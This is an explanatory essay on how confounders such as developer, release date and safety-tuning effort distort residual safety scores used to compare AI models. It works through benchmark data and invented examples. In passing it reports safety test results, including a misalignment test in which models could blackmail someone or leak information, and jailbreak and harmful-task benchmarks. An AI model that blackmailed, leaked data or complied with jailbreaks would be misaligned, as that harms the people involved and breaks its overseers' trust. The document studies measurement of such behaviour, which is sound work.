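# Confounding by developer, release date and safety-tuning effort when comparing the safety of AI models

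## What residual safety scores are and why model comparisons use them

A residual safety score is the part of an AI model's result on a safety test that the model's general ability does not predict. Researchers use it to compare models of unequal ability and to ask whether one developer's models behave more safely than another's at the same level of ability.

Amazon's Nova-Pro and Mistral's Mistral-Large are about equally capable on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, where their providers report scores of 46.9% and 44.0%. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested both on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for models with access to software tools. The safety score is one minus the average share of each task's grading criteria that the model meets. Nova-Pro scored 0.75 and Mistral-Large 0.24.

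A gap of that size could arise because Amazon put more work into safety training, has a stricter policy on what its models should refuse, used newer data, or trained on material close to the test. Some of the gap could also come from poor tool use, which GPQA does not measure, because AgentHarm gives the same credit to a model that tries a task and fails as to one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score in the comparison, 0.89, but the second-lowest GPQA score of the eighteen models.

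A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, so that it follows instructions and declines requests the developer does not want it to meet. A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions across dozens of academic subjects. A safety benchmark has the same form, but its score should reflect whether the model behaves acceptably, for example by refusing to help with a crime.

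### From benchmark results to a residual

Any single capability benchmark is a narrow measure, so most analyses combine several into one capability score. The usual recipe comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They start from a table with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. From each column they subtract its mean, and they divide by its standard deviation, which puts easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. They then run a principal component analysis. This procedure looks for a set of weights, one per benchmark, under which the weighted sum of results varies as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, or the sum could grow without limit.) That set of weights is the first principal component, and each model's capability score is its own weighted sum:

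capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here the z's are the model's standardised results on twelve benchmarks and the w's are the weights. When models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, the weights are similar and the score is close to a plain average. In the sample that Ren and colleagues used, scores range from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B Instruct. The score has no natural unit, and a difference between two scores is meaningful only within that sample.

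The residual takes one more step. A regression fits a straight line through all the models, with capability on one axis and safety on the other:

predicted safety score = a + b × capability score

residual safety score = safety score − predicted safety score

Wang and colleagues tabulate both GPQA and AgentHarm results for eighteen models, which is enough to illustrate the adjustment using GPQA alone as the capability score. They do not report this fit, which is calculated here from their table. The fitted line predicts AgentHarm scores of 0.56 for Nova-Pro and 0.55 for Mistral-Large, leaving residuals of +0.19 and −0.31. The adjustment shrinks the gap between the two models only from 0.51 to 0.50 because the line is almost flat. GPQA accounts for about 2% of the variance in AgentHarm scores in this sample, and when capability predicts so little, the residuals are close to the raw scores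 shifted by a constant.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous tools, also reports a weak correlation, about 0.10, between its safety measure and LMArena Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both have high Elo ratings but very different safety scores.

The residuals in the AgentHarm example follow a pattern that looks like a developer effect. All three Mistral models fall below the line, and both Amazon models lie above it. Meta's models don't fit this pattern. Llama-3.1-70B is 0.22 above the line, while Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size with a slightly better GPQA result, is 0.17 below it. The difference between them comes from something that changed within Meta between the two releases.

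By construction, residuals average zero across the sample and are uncorrelated with capability within it. A model with a positive residual is therefore safer than models of its capability in the sample tend to be, but it may still be quite unsafe. Adding or dropping models shifts the fitted line and so changes the residuals.

### Where the concern came from

Ren and colleagues worried that a developer could train a larger model, get a higher score on a benchmark labelled as measuring safety, and announce progress on safety. They called this safetywashing, and wanted to find out which benchmarks allow it, not to rank models. They computed capability scores for 26 chat models using the first principal component of results on 12 capability benchmarks, which captured 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders, between the capability score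 and each safety benchmark, after orienting every safety benchmark so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability score | Rank variance left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 32% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 34% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts built to defeat refusals | −31.4% | 90% |
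| MACHIAVELLI | behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | 75% |
| Sycophancy | does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | 55% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | 23% |

The last column is one minus the squared correlation, calculated from the figures that Ren and colleagues give. For scale, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics scores of the two main American college admission tests, and find an average correlation of 67.5% among their own capability benchmarks. By comparison, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined have this problem.

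All of these are correlations, which describe a benchmark across a set of models. *Safetywashing* does not report residuals, which describe individual models. It recommends building benchmarks whose design already excludes capability, rather than adjusting scores for it. Ren and colleagues are sceptical that adjustment would last. They point out that early research on image classifiers proposed robustness metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

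The exact numbers deserve some caution. In the version that Ren and colleagues published at NeurIPS, which uses 22 chat models and 14 capability benchmarks, the first component again explains 71% of the variance, but the three MACHIAVELLI correlations run from 0.46 to 0.55, with the opposite sign. The sizes match so closely that the most likely cause seems to be that the score was reversed. Anyone who quotes MACHIAVELLI as evidence should check whether a higher score means better or worse behavior. A model's residual can also depend on which benchmarks go into the capability score. ETHICS correlates at 62% with a score made only of mathematics benchmarks and at 85% with one made of common-sense benchmarks.

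### Whether safety benchmarks track capability

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger data set for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting had distorted the rankings, and analysed the other 48. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and compared how the models ranked across benchmarks.

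Capability benchmarks ranked the models in much the same order whatever the benchmarks were labelled as measuring, but safety benchmarks often ranked them differently even when they shared a label. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. The direction of the correlation with capability varied, and it was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, meaning that more capable models did worse.

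Desai and colleagues also checked the answers to individual test items. For each pair of benchmarks they fitted a model from item response theory, in which the chance of passing an item depends on the model's ability and the item's difficulty. They fitted it once with a single ability shared across both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each, and measured how much better the separate version predicted held-out answers. A gain near zero means that one ability describes both benchmarks. The average gain was:

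- 0.012 between pairs of capability benchmarks
- 0.012 between ethics and capability benchmarks
- 0.016 between unsafe-behaviour and capability benchmarks
- 0.032 between safety benchmarks with the same label
- 0.062 between refusal benchmarks and over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise a model for declining harmless requests

The item-level results broadly agree with the rank correlations, and Desai and colleagues present them that way. But the rank correlations implicate four safety concepts, while the item-level figures offered in support cover only ethics and unsafe behaviour. That leaves the rank correlations as the only evidence against the bias and privacy benchmarks. The item-level model also cannot represent an inverse relationship, so Desai and colleagues had to reverse the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores before fitting it.

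There is no general answer to how much of safety is capability, so residual scores need a separate estimate for each benchmark. Averaging several safety benchmarks into one score before taking the residual is risky, especially since the best-fitting model in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses three factors to explain scores on eight safety benchmarks.

### Who has computed residuals

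Desai and colleagues propose, as future work, regressing every benchmark on the first principal component and repeating the analysis on the residuals. Wang and colleagues did something similar with a smaller set of models. They converted scores to ranks, regressed both a safety benchmark and an outside measure on capability rank (from the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA results), and correlated the two sets of residuals.

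AgentHarm residuals correlated at +0.72 with residuals from a separate jailbreak test across 19 models. This is decent evidence that residuals can reflect more than measurement noise, although the two tests should agree because both score compliance with harmful requests. When Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers instead of single models, the interval for the correlation was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, because 19 models from a handful of companies provide much less independent information than 19 unrelated models would. For every safety benchmark, the adjusted correlation with success at ordinary customer-service tasks was between -0.23 and +0.23.

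*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a related calculation for ten models in ten languages. Across the hundred model-language pairs, higher scores on a multilingual version of MMLU are associated with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After subtracting each model's average and each language's average, the correlation is −0.03. The apparent link between ability and safety therefore comes almost entirely from differences between models and between languages, and models differ in many ways besides ability.

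### What the capability score itself measures

The regression also assumes that the first principal component measures capability. This is a question of construct validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the component often does not measure capability. Model size predicts benchmark results so strongly that the first component tends to become a stand-in for size, as does the main factor in the statistical models psychologists use for human intelligence. The conference version of Ren and colleagues' paper is consistent with this, reporting a correlation of 0.96 between capability scores and the computing power used for training. A residual against such a score comes close to measuring how safe a model is for its size, which is reasonable to want to know but differs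 from how safe it is for its capability.

Most safety comparisons still use one number for capability. Kearns proposes a structured capabilities model, in which model size influences several capabilities, and these determine the benchmark results, along with measurement error. This model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the standard factor model did, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than the method based on principal components. *AI Cartography* (2026) tests bifactor models, which give every benchmark one general factor and one factor specific to its domain, and cautions that a more complicated model may fit better without describing the structure more accurately.

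### The four omitted factors

Even a perfect capability score would not resolve the puzzle of Nova-Pro and Mistral-Large. An omitted factor is one that affects the safety score and correlates with capability but is not included in the regression. Its effect ends up partly in the residual and partly in the slope, in proportions given by a standard formula. Capability does correlate with other factors in practice. Of the 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, eight are Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models, including the two least capable in the sample, so at the bottom of the range the effect of low capability is hard to separate from the effect of Alibaba's training recipe.

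Post-training investment, or safety-tuning effort, is one of four omitted factors that recur in these comparisons. It is the data, computing power and staff time a developer uses to make a model behave safely, and developers rarely disclose it. Its effect can be large. Ren and colleagues found that scores on a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks had a correlation with capability of −0.25 among models straight from pretraining and +0.55 among chat models.

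Developer policy is the choice of what a model should refuse. Desai and colleagues found that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so two developers with equal skill and budgets can choose different levels of refusal and get different safety scores.

A model's training-data vintage is the date when its training data ends. Later models tend to be more capable, and later text probably contains more discussion of chatbots, jailbreaks and safety tests.

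Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, appear in the training data. It can raise a safety score without changing how the model behaves elsewhere, and Ren and colleagues mention it as one possible reason why TruthfulQA scores correlate so strongly with capability.

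## Deciding which question the comparison is meant to answer

An analyst who wants to know how higher capability would change a model's behaviour has to adjust for safety-tuning effort to remove the influence of safety training. The analyst should not make this adjustment when asking which developer does better safety work, because it would remove the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

An estimand is the exact quantity that a comparison should estimate. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask researchers to state it precisely, and warn that a goal defined only within a statistical model has a doubtful connection to theory. Residual safety scores are open to this criticism because "the part of the score that the regression does not predict" describes a calculation, and it isn't obvious which fact about an AI model or its developer that calculation is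 meant to measure.

### Three estimands

The ranking question is whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as capability does. A rank correlation answers it for the models in the sample, and the analyst doesn't need to adjust for anything. Even if ETHICS scores correlate with capability scores only because developers of capable models also train on moral scenarios, the benchmark adds little to what the capability scores show.

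The scaling question is what would happen to safety if capability rose and all else stayed the same. This is a causal question, and its answer is a slope, in points of safety per unit of capability. The correlation can be high even when the slope is tiny. For example, if every model scores between 0.90 and 0.92 on a safety benchmark, the scores may track capability almost perfectly even though the best model is only two points above the worst. A user called nostalgebraist raised this distinction in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a forum post about *Safetywashing* by adamk, Ren and colleagues.

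The scaling question must also specify how capability rises, since nobody can set a capability score directly. More pretraining and more post-training can both raise capability, but they affect safety differently. In the most natural version of the question, a developer pretrains for longer on data from the same period, then applies the same post-training recipe and refusal policy as before.

The credit question is how much of a model's safety score comes from its developer's safety work. The analyst can make this precise by comparing the model's score with what the same pretrained model would have scored after the amount of safety training typical that year. This idea is close to what Ren and colleagues call differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that help safety more than they help other attributes. The analyst also has to decide whether a strict refusal policy counts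 as safety work, since a developer can use one to raise scores on refusal tests without much skill.

A customer choosing between Nova-Pro and Mistral-Large may not need to adjust for developer, release date or safety-tuning effort. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the choice of model as the treatment and the prompt as the possible confounder. For example, if a company's software sends harder prompts to larger models, those models look worse than they are. AgentHarm gives both models the same tasks, so the raw gap of 0.51 shows how much the AgentHarm score changes when a customer switches between them. Residuals become relevant when someone asks why the gap exists.

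### One factor, two roles

The scaling question and the credit question pull in opposite directions, which a made-up example shows. Developer X has three models with capability scores of 1, 2 and 3, and developer Y has three with scores of 3, 4 and 5. Y does more safety tuning, worth 0.20 points on the safety benchmark:

safety score = 0.40 + 0.05 × capability score + 0.20 (for Y's models only)

A single line fitted to all six models has a slope of 0.11, more than twice the true 0.05, because Y's models are both more capable and better tuned. The average residual is +0.04 for Y and −0.04 for X, a gap of 0.08, which understates the true difference of 0.20 between the developers.

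Developer fixed effects, which give each developer its own intercept, bring the slope back to 0.05, the right answer to the scaling question. But every residual is now zero, so anyone who reads the residuals as credit would conclude that X and Y do equally good safety work. The missing 0.20 is now part of the difference between the two intercepts. In real data that difference would also include the effects of refusal policy, data sources and everything else that a developer does in the same way for all its models, so it wouldn't isolate credit either.

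### The causal diagram

A causal diagram draws an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. For comparisons of this kind, a reasonable diagram has these arrows:

- developer → pretraining, safety-tuning effort, refusal policy, contamination
- release date → the same four, through budgets, published research and the data then available
- pretraining → capability score, safety score
- post-training, including safety tuning → capability score, safety score
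- refusal policy → safety score, through what post-training rewards
- contamination → the score on whichever benchmark leaked
- capability → safety score, which is the arrow that the scaling question is about

A confounder is a common cause of the two things whose relationship one is studying. Release date is a confounder for the scaling question, because later models tend to be trained with more computing power and also benefit from newer safety methods. The base model, the pretrained model that others start from, can also be a confounder. Two abilities can rise together across fine-tuned models simply because some of them started from a stronger base. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) treated the base model as a confounder throughout *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a study of more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks.

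A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. If post-training makes a model better at following instructions, and the model obeys a company's rule against revealing customer data as a result, instruction following is the mediator between post-training and the safer behaviour. An analyst who compares only models that follow instructions equally well leaves this part of post-training's benefit out of the estimate.

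A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it can create an association between them where none existed. The decision to release a model can act as a collider. If developers shelve models that are neither capable nor safe, the less capable models that reach the public will tend to be the safer ones, even if capability and safety are unrelated across all the models they trained. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* describes the same problem in medicine, where selection into a study amounts to adjusting for a collider. The problem also occurs on leaderboards. Jin and colleagues suggest that Qwen models are common on the leaderboard they used because fine-tuning these models gives people large, obvious gains.

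The standard rule for choosing what to adjust for is the back-door criterion, which *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains. The analyst adjusts for enough variables to block every route by which the supposed cause and the outcome could be associated without one affecting the other, but for nothing that the supposed cause itself changes. The right variables therefore depend on the question. When capability is the supposed cause, post-training is a confounder because it affects both the capability and safety scores. When safety tuning is the supposed cause, the analyst should not adjust for capability, because the tuning changes it.

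### Capability scores measured after post-training

Most capability scores come from finished models, after post-training has changed their capability. Ren and colleagues also analysed base models but report the chat results by default.

Even a little post-training can change a model's score on a capability benchmark. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen-2.5 models and Llama-3-8B on roughly 500 instruction-following examples, and scores on difficult mathematics problems rose. They think some of the gains after post-training come from better instruction following rather than better mathematics. Because they used instruction data, their experiment doesn't settle how much safety tuning changes a capability score, or in which direction.

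If safety tuning raises the capability score, comparing models at equal capability leaves out whatever part of the tuning's benefit works through capability. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises, as a general rule, against controlling for variables measured after the treatment when estimating effects. Controlling for capability also introduces the collider problem, because pretraining and post-training both affect the capability score.

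Suppose two models each score 70 on a capability test. The first would have scored 66 from pretraining alone and gained 4 points from post-training, while the second would have scored 58 and gained 12. Pretraining strength and post-training gains may be unrelated across all models, but among models that score 70, those with stronger pretraining must have gained less from post-training. If the second model's larger gain came from greater safety-tuning effort, the comparison pairs more effort with weaker pretraining.

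This matters when pretraining affects safety in a way that the capability score doesn't capture. For instance, the model with weaker pretraining may know less about biological weapons and so look safer on WMDP, which tests such knowledge. The comparison would then make its safety tuning look more effective than it is. On a benchmark where stronger pretraining improves the safety score, the comparison would make the tuning look less effective than it is. Both errors reverse if safety tuning lowers the capability score, because the more heavily tuned model must then have had stronger pretraining to reach 70.

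*When less conditioning provides better estimates* describes both problems in sociological studies that estimate how a mother's education affects her child's while holding the father's education constant. The mother's education may affect the child's partly through the father's. Unmeasured traits of the father also affect both his education and the child's, so holding his education constant creates an association between those traits and the mother's education.

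It is unclear how large the collider bias would be for AI models. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (2014) cites simulations in which a related bias, called M-bias, is small in many realistic settings. This is only slightly reassuring, because M-bias concerns variables fixed before the treatment, and a chat model's capability score comes after it. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* simulates a closer case, in which body weight is a mediator for deaths from heart disease and genes affect both weight and deaths. Including body weight in the analysis caused more bias than leaving it out, although which choice causes more bias depends on how strong each influence is.

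Dropping capability altogether is a poor way to answer the credit question, because developers with strong pretraining may also spend more on safety. Measuring capability on the base model, before any safety tuning, would be better. The tuning can't affect that score, so the score can't be a mediator of the tuning's effect or a common effect of tuning and pretraining. Where a developer hasn't released the base model, pretraining compute is a plausible substitute because it closely tracks capability scores. Ren and colleagues could obtain or estimate it for 21 of their 26 chat models.

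A third option is to build the capability score from benchmarks on which post-training changes scores little. Jin and colleagues found that pretraining mostly determines general reasoning, as measured by tests such as BBH. But when they added two more base models to the analysis, the factor they had labelled general reasoning became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. I trust this option less than a score from the base model.

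### Do the "Safetywashing" correlations need a causal reading?

A reader called shash42 raised the causal objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, suggesting that the correlations might only reflect how AI progress happened to go. More capable models came out later, when more safety research was available, so developers may have applied more safety measures to them. shash42 added that if developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their models, benchmarks of that knowledge will begin to correlate positively with capability. Someone could also deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by picking models that had received safety interventions.

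Adam Khoja, a co-author of *Safetywashing*, replied under the forum name adamk. He agreed that the correlations should not be taken as evidence of an intrinsic or causal connection. They depend on which capability benchmarks and models the analyst chooses, and he did not claim that they would hold for more capable models or new safety techniques. According to the post itself, truthfulness had seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models. Khoja thought the method made most sense within a class of models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family.

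This answer is complete if the correlations only have to address the ranking question. But Khoja also called them a starting point for finding out which safety issues will persist with scale, and the paper suggests that researchers may do better to leave alone problems that scale is likely to solve. That advice depends on the answer to the scaling question. If truthfulness has risen with capability only because the developers of larger models worked more on it, researchers who followed the advice would stop doing the work that caused the improvement. A forecast can rely on a correlation as long as developers keep behaving as they did before, but this advice is meant to change what people do.

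The paper's wording is also stronger than the reply's. Ren and colleagues write that scores on ETHICS, TruthfulQA and seven other benchmarks can rise "simply by increasing the capabilities of the model or scaling pre-training compute".

The base-model results are a better defence than the reply. Ren and colleagues report that their results generally do not change much for base models, which have not yet been through safety tuning. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the correlation with capability is 64.2% among base models and 78.7% among chat models, so much of the association exists before post-training begins. Differences in developer and in the age of the training data could still produce some of it. The defence also fails for tests of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, where shash42's objection looks right to me because the correlation changes sign between base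 and chat models.

Ren and colleagues also recommend judging new safety techniques partly by whether they make safety rise with scale. This complicates the credit question, because if every developer adopted such a technique, its benefit would be part of the fitted line and would not show up in the residuals. Residuals can only reflect safety work that some developers in the sample do and others do not.

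| Question | Adjust for | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking: does the benchmark order models as capability does? | Nothing | All the omitted factors |
| Scaling: how would higher capability change safety? | Developer, release date, safety-tuning effort, refusal policy, contamination | Anything that higher capability itself changes, such as instruction following |
| Credit: how much did the developer's safety work add? | Pretraining strength, measured before post-training; release date; contamination | Developer; safety-tuning effort; capability measured after post-training; refusal policy, if it counts as safety work |

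## How omitted factors distort residual scores

In the made-up comparison of developers X and Y, a single line fitted to all six models had a slope of 0.11, although the true effect of capability was 0.05. The omitted-variable formula accounts for the extra 0.06 and also gives the error in each model's residual.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose that a model's safety score depends on its capability score and on one other factor, such as safety-tuning effort:

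safety = a + b × capability + g × effort

Here b is the true slope, the change in safety when capability rises by one unit and effort stays the same, and g is the effect of one unit of effort. Noise and other influences also affect real scores, but the derivation still holds if these are unrelated to capability.

More capable models may get more tuning, or less. A regression of effort on capability describes the pattern:

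effort = c + d × capability + leftover effort

The slope d is the number of units by which effort rises, on average, for each unit of capability. Leftover effort is the amount a model received above or below what is typical at its capability, and it is uncorrelated with capability by construction. Substituting this line into the equation for safety gives:

safety = (a + g × c) + (b + g × d) × capability + g × leftover effort

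An analyst without data on effort regresses safety on capability alone. Leftover effort is uncorrelated with capability, so it cannot tilt the fitted line and ends up in the residual:

fitted slope = b + g × d

residual safety score = g × leftover effort

For X and Y, the omitted factor is whether a model comes from Y. Coming from Y adds 0.20 points, and the share of models from Y rises by 0.30 per unit of capability, so the fitted slope is 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.11.

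Developers get credit in residual scores only for safety tuning beyond the amount that usually goes with their models' capability. If every developer did safety tuning in exact proportion to capability, all the residuals would be zero, however much the amount of tuning differed between developers.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) writes the bias as the same product and suggests checking it by running the regression with and without the omitted variable and comparing the two coefficients. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls the general version Cochran's formula and assumes no statistical model for the data, so the formula holds exactly in any sample, provided that b and g are the coefficients from the longer regression. The formula can't establish whether those coefficients are causal effects.

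With several omitted factors, one product is added for each:

fitted slope = b + g₁ × d₁ + g₂ × d₂ + …

The products can cancel, so a fitted slope close to the true one doesn't show that the residuals are clean. Adding a control variable can also increase the bias. According to *Long Story Short* (2021), controls that explain the outcome leave less room for omitted-variable bias, but controls that explain the supposed cause leave less of its variation, which amplifies the bias from any factors still omitted. Release date is a likely example because it closely tracks capability, though it also helps explain safety.

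The slope d depends on which models are in the sample, so adding models can change both d and the fitted slope. Wang and colleagues measured specificity on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether they are unsafe. Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model correctly calls harmless. Its correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 across their first nine models to 0.16 when they expanded the sample to twenty. Chance can cause a change this large in small samples, and so can a change in the mix of developers.

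### Nine invented models

The distortion is easiest to see in data where the right answer is known. Developers A, B and C each have three models. A's have capability scores of 1 to 3 and no safety tuning, B's have scores of 4 to 6 and one unit of tuning, and C's have scores of 7 to 9 and two units. Each unit of capability lowers the safety score by 2 points and each unit of effort raises it by 15:

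safety = 50 − 2 × capability + 15 × effort

| Model | Capability | Effort | Safety | Predicted from capability | Residual | Leftover effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 48 | 45 | +3 | +0.2 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 46 | 47.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| A3 | 3 | 0 | 44 | 50 | −6 | −0.4 |
| B4 | 4 | 1 | 57 | 52.5 | +4.5 | +0.3 |
| B5 | 5 | 1 | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| B6 | 6 | 1 | 53 | 57.5 | −4.5 | −0.3 |
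| C7 | 7 | 2 | 66 | 60 | +6 | +0.4 |
| C8 | 8 | 2 | 64 | 62.5 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| C9 | 9 | 2 | 62 | 65 | −3 | −0.2 |

Effort rises by 0.3 units per unit of capability across the nine models, so the formula gives a fitted slope of −2 + 15 × 0.3 = +2.5. The fitted line is 42.5 + 2.5 × capability, and each residual is 15 times the leftover effort in the last column.

Within each developer, the more capable models are less safe. Across all the models, though, the Spearman correlation between capability and safety is 0.80, close to the figures Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS and TruthfulQA. An analyst who saw only the capability and safety scores might well conclude that larger models are safer and that safety will improve without special work.

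The residuals also give C too little credit for its extra tuning, which is worth 30 points over A's at equal capability. C's average residual is +1.5 and A's is −1.5, a gap of only 3 points. C's models are also 6 units more capable on average, and the fitted line attributes 15 × 0.3 × 6 = 27 points of the tuning benefit to that difference. The raw averages, 64 for C and 46 for A, are 18 points apart, so in this example ignoring capability altogether would have given an estimate closer to the true 30 points.

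The ranking of individual models is even worse. A1, which had no safety tuning, ranks third of the nine, and C9, which had the most, ranks seventh. Among each developer's models, the residual falls by 4.5 points per unit of capability, because the fitted line rises by 2.5 points while the scores fall by 2. Each developer's smallest model therefore looks safe for its capability, while its flagship looks unsafe. As a result, a comparison between developers depends heavily on which of their models the analyst includes.

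### Simpson's paradox

The nine models show Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a population may reverse within its subgroups (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013). In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit and colleagues argue that the paradox is more common than people think, and most likely when someone draws conclusions about one level from data on another. Researchers comparing safety do this whenever they use differences between developers to predict what will happen as one developer scales up its models.

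Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) show in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* that holding another variable constant can reverse, weaken or strengthen an association. *XL-SafetyBench* provides an example of weakening. Across its hundred model-language pairs, accuracy on the multilingual MMLU correlates at +0.84 with cultural sensitivity. The correlation falls to +0.23 once the averages for each model and each language are subtracted. English averages 89.2% on MMLU and 69.5% on cultural sensitivity, while German averages 86.2% and 51.6%, so part of the original correlation comes from differences between languages.

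*Linear Model and Extensions* gives a condition for a reversal. When the correlation across all models is positive, holding the omitted factor constant makes it negative if

correlation(safety, factor) × correlation(capability, factor) > correlation(safety, capability)

For the nine models, effort has a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with safety and 0.95 with capability. The product of these, 0.93, is larger than the 0.86 correlation between safety and capability, so that correlation becomes negative after controlling for effort.

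Under this condition, an omitted factor can reverse a weak published correlation more easily than a strong one. *PropensityBench* takes its correlation of about 0.10 between capability and safety to imply that making models smarter does not inherently make them safer. But an omitted factor that had a correlation of just 0.32 with both capability and safety would be enough to hide a negative relationship, and one that correlated positively with one and negatively with the other could hide a substantial positive relationship. In the invented data, capability lowers safety by 2 points per unit, yet the fitted slope would be exactly zero if a unit of effort were worth 6.7 points instead of 15. The weak correlation is therefore good evidence that a user can't infer a model's safety from its Elo rating, but poor evidence about how capability affects safety. A correlation of 0.82, like the one for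 ETHICS, is much harder to reverse, because the product of the omitted factor's two correlations would have to exceed 0.82, which would require a correlation of about 0.91 with each variable if the two were equal.

Wang and colleagues provide the closest real counterpart to the nine models. They extended their sample to 41 models from 12 developers and measured two kinds of safety. The misalignment test puts a model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and the jailbreak test sends it forbidden requests wrapped in three published jailbreak templates. They then calculated rank correlations between capability and safety for each developer with at least four models:

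| Developer | Capability and jailbreak safety | Capability and misalignment safety | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.80 | −0.90 | 5 |
| Anthropic | +0.67 | +0.71 | 5 |
| OpenAI | +0.64 | +0.59 | 8 |
| Google | −0.40 | −0.60 | 4 |
| Meta | −0.40 | −0.40 | 4 |
| Mistral | −0.40 | −1.00 | 4 |
| Weighted average | +0.26 | −0.14 | 30 |
| All models together | +0.34 | −0.16 | 40 or 41 |

The average correlations within developers are close to the correlations across all models, so there is no overall reversal, but the developers differ a lot. If capability improves safety at OpenAI and reduces it at Mistral, no single slope is true of both, and a regression that adjusted perfectly for safety-tuning effort would still produce an average that describes neither company.

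However, the individual figures in this table are too uncertain to support a theory about any one developer. If four models were ordered at random, the correlation would be −0.40 or lower three times in eight, and it would be −1.00, Mistral's figure, one time in 24. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on these tests, which leaves little room for differences among them.

Models with similar capability scores can behave very differently. Among three models scoring near 0.8, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking at a rate of 0.99, xAI's Grok-4.3 at 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 at 0.19. Factors other than MMLU and GPQA results have a large effect on this test, and these could include both safety tuning and abilities that those two benchmarks miss.

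### Explaining residuals in a second regression

Suppose A, B and C now disclose their tuning effort. An analyst might regress the nine existing residuals on effort to estimate how much tuning helps. The slope is 1.5 points per unit of effort, a tenth of the true 15.

The error arises because effort and capability rise together. The first regression attributes most of the benefit of effort to capability and removes it from the safety scores. The second regression then uses all the variation in effort, even though the part that moves with capability can no longer explain any of the variation in the residuals.

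The estimated slope is 90% too low because the analyst divides by all the variation in effort, including the part that capability explains. To get the slope, the analyst multiplies each model's residual by the difference between its effort and the average effort, adds up the nine products, and divides by the sum of the squared differences. The products sum to 9 and the squares to 6, so the slope is 9 / 6 = 1.5. But capability explains 90% of the variation in effort, or 5.4 of the 6. Dividing by the remaining 0.6 gives the correct slope, 9 / 0.6 = 15.

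In general, for one factor and one capability score:

two-step slope = g × (1 − share of the factor's variance that capability explains)

The analyst recovers three-quarters of the true effect if the correlation between effort and capability is 0.5, but only a tenth in the invented data, where the correlation is 0.95. If the two are uncorrelated, the error disappears, though in that case effort would not have biased the slope anyway.

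The remedy comes from the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, which statisticians have known since a 1907 paper by Yule, according to *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020). It states that the coefficient of one predictor in a multiple regression equals the result of two simpler steps:

1. Regress that predictor on all the other predictors and keep the residuals.
2. Regress the outcome on those residuals.

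For the nine models, the first step produces the leftover effort, and regressing safety on it gives a coefficient of 15. The result is the same whether the outcome is the raw or the residual safety score. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that residualising the predictor is crucial, while residualising the outcome is optional. The analyst who regressed residual safety scores on raw effort had skipped the necessary step of residualising effort.

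The simplest approach is to regress safety on capability and effort together. Someone who has only the residuals can regress them on both capability and effort. For the nine models, this gives coefficients of 15 for effort and −4.5 for capability. The −4.5 is not the effect of capability, because it equals the true slope of −2 minus the 2.5 that the first regression already removed.

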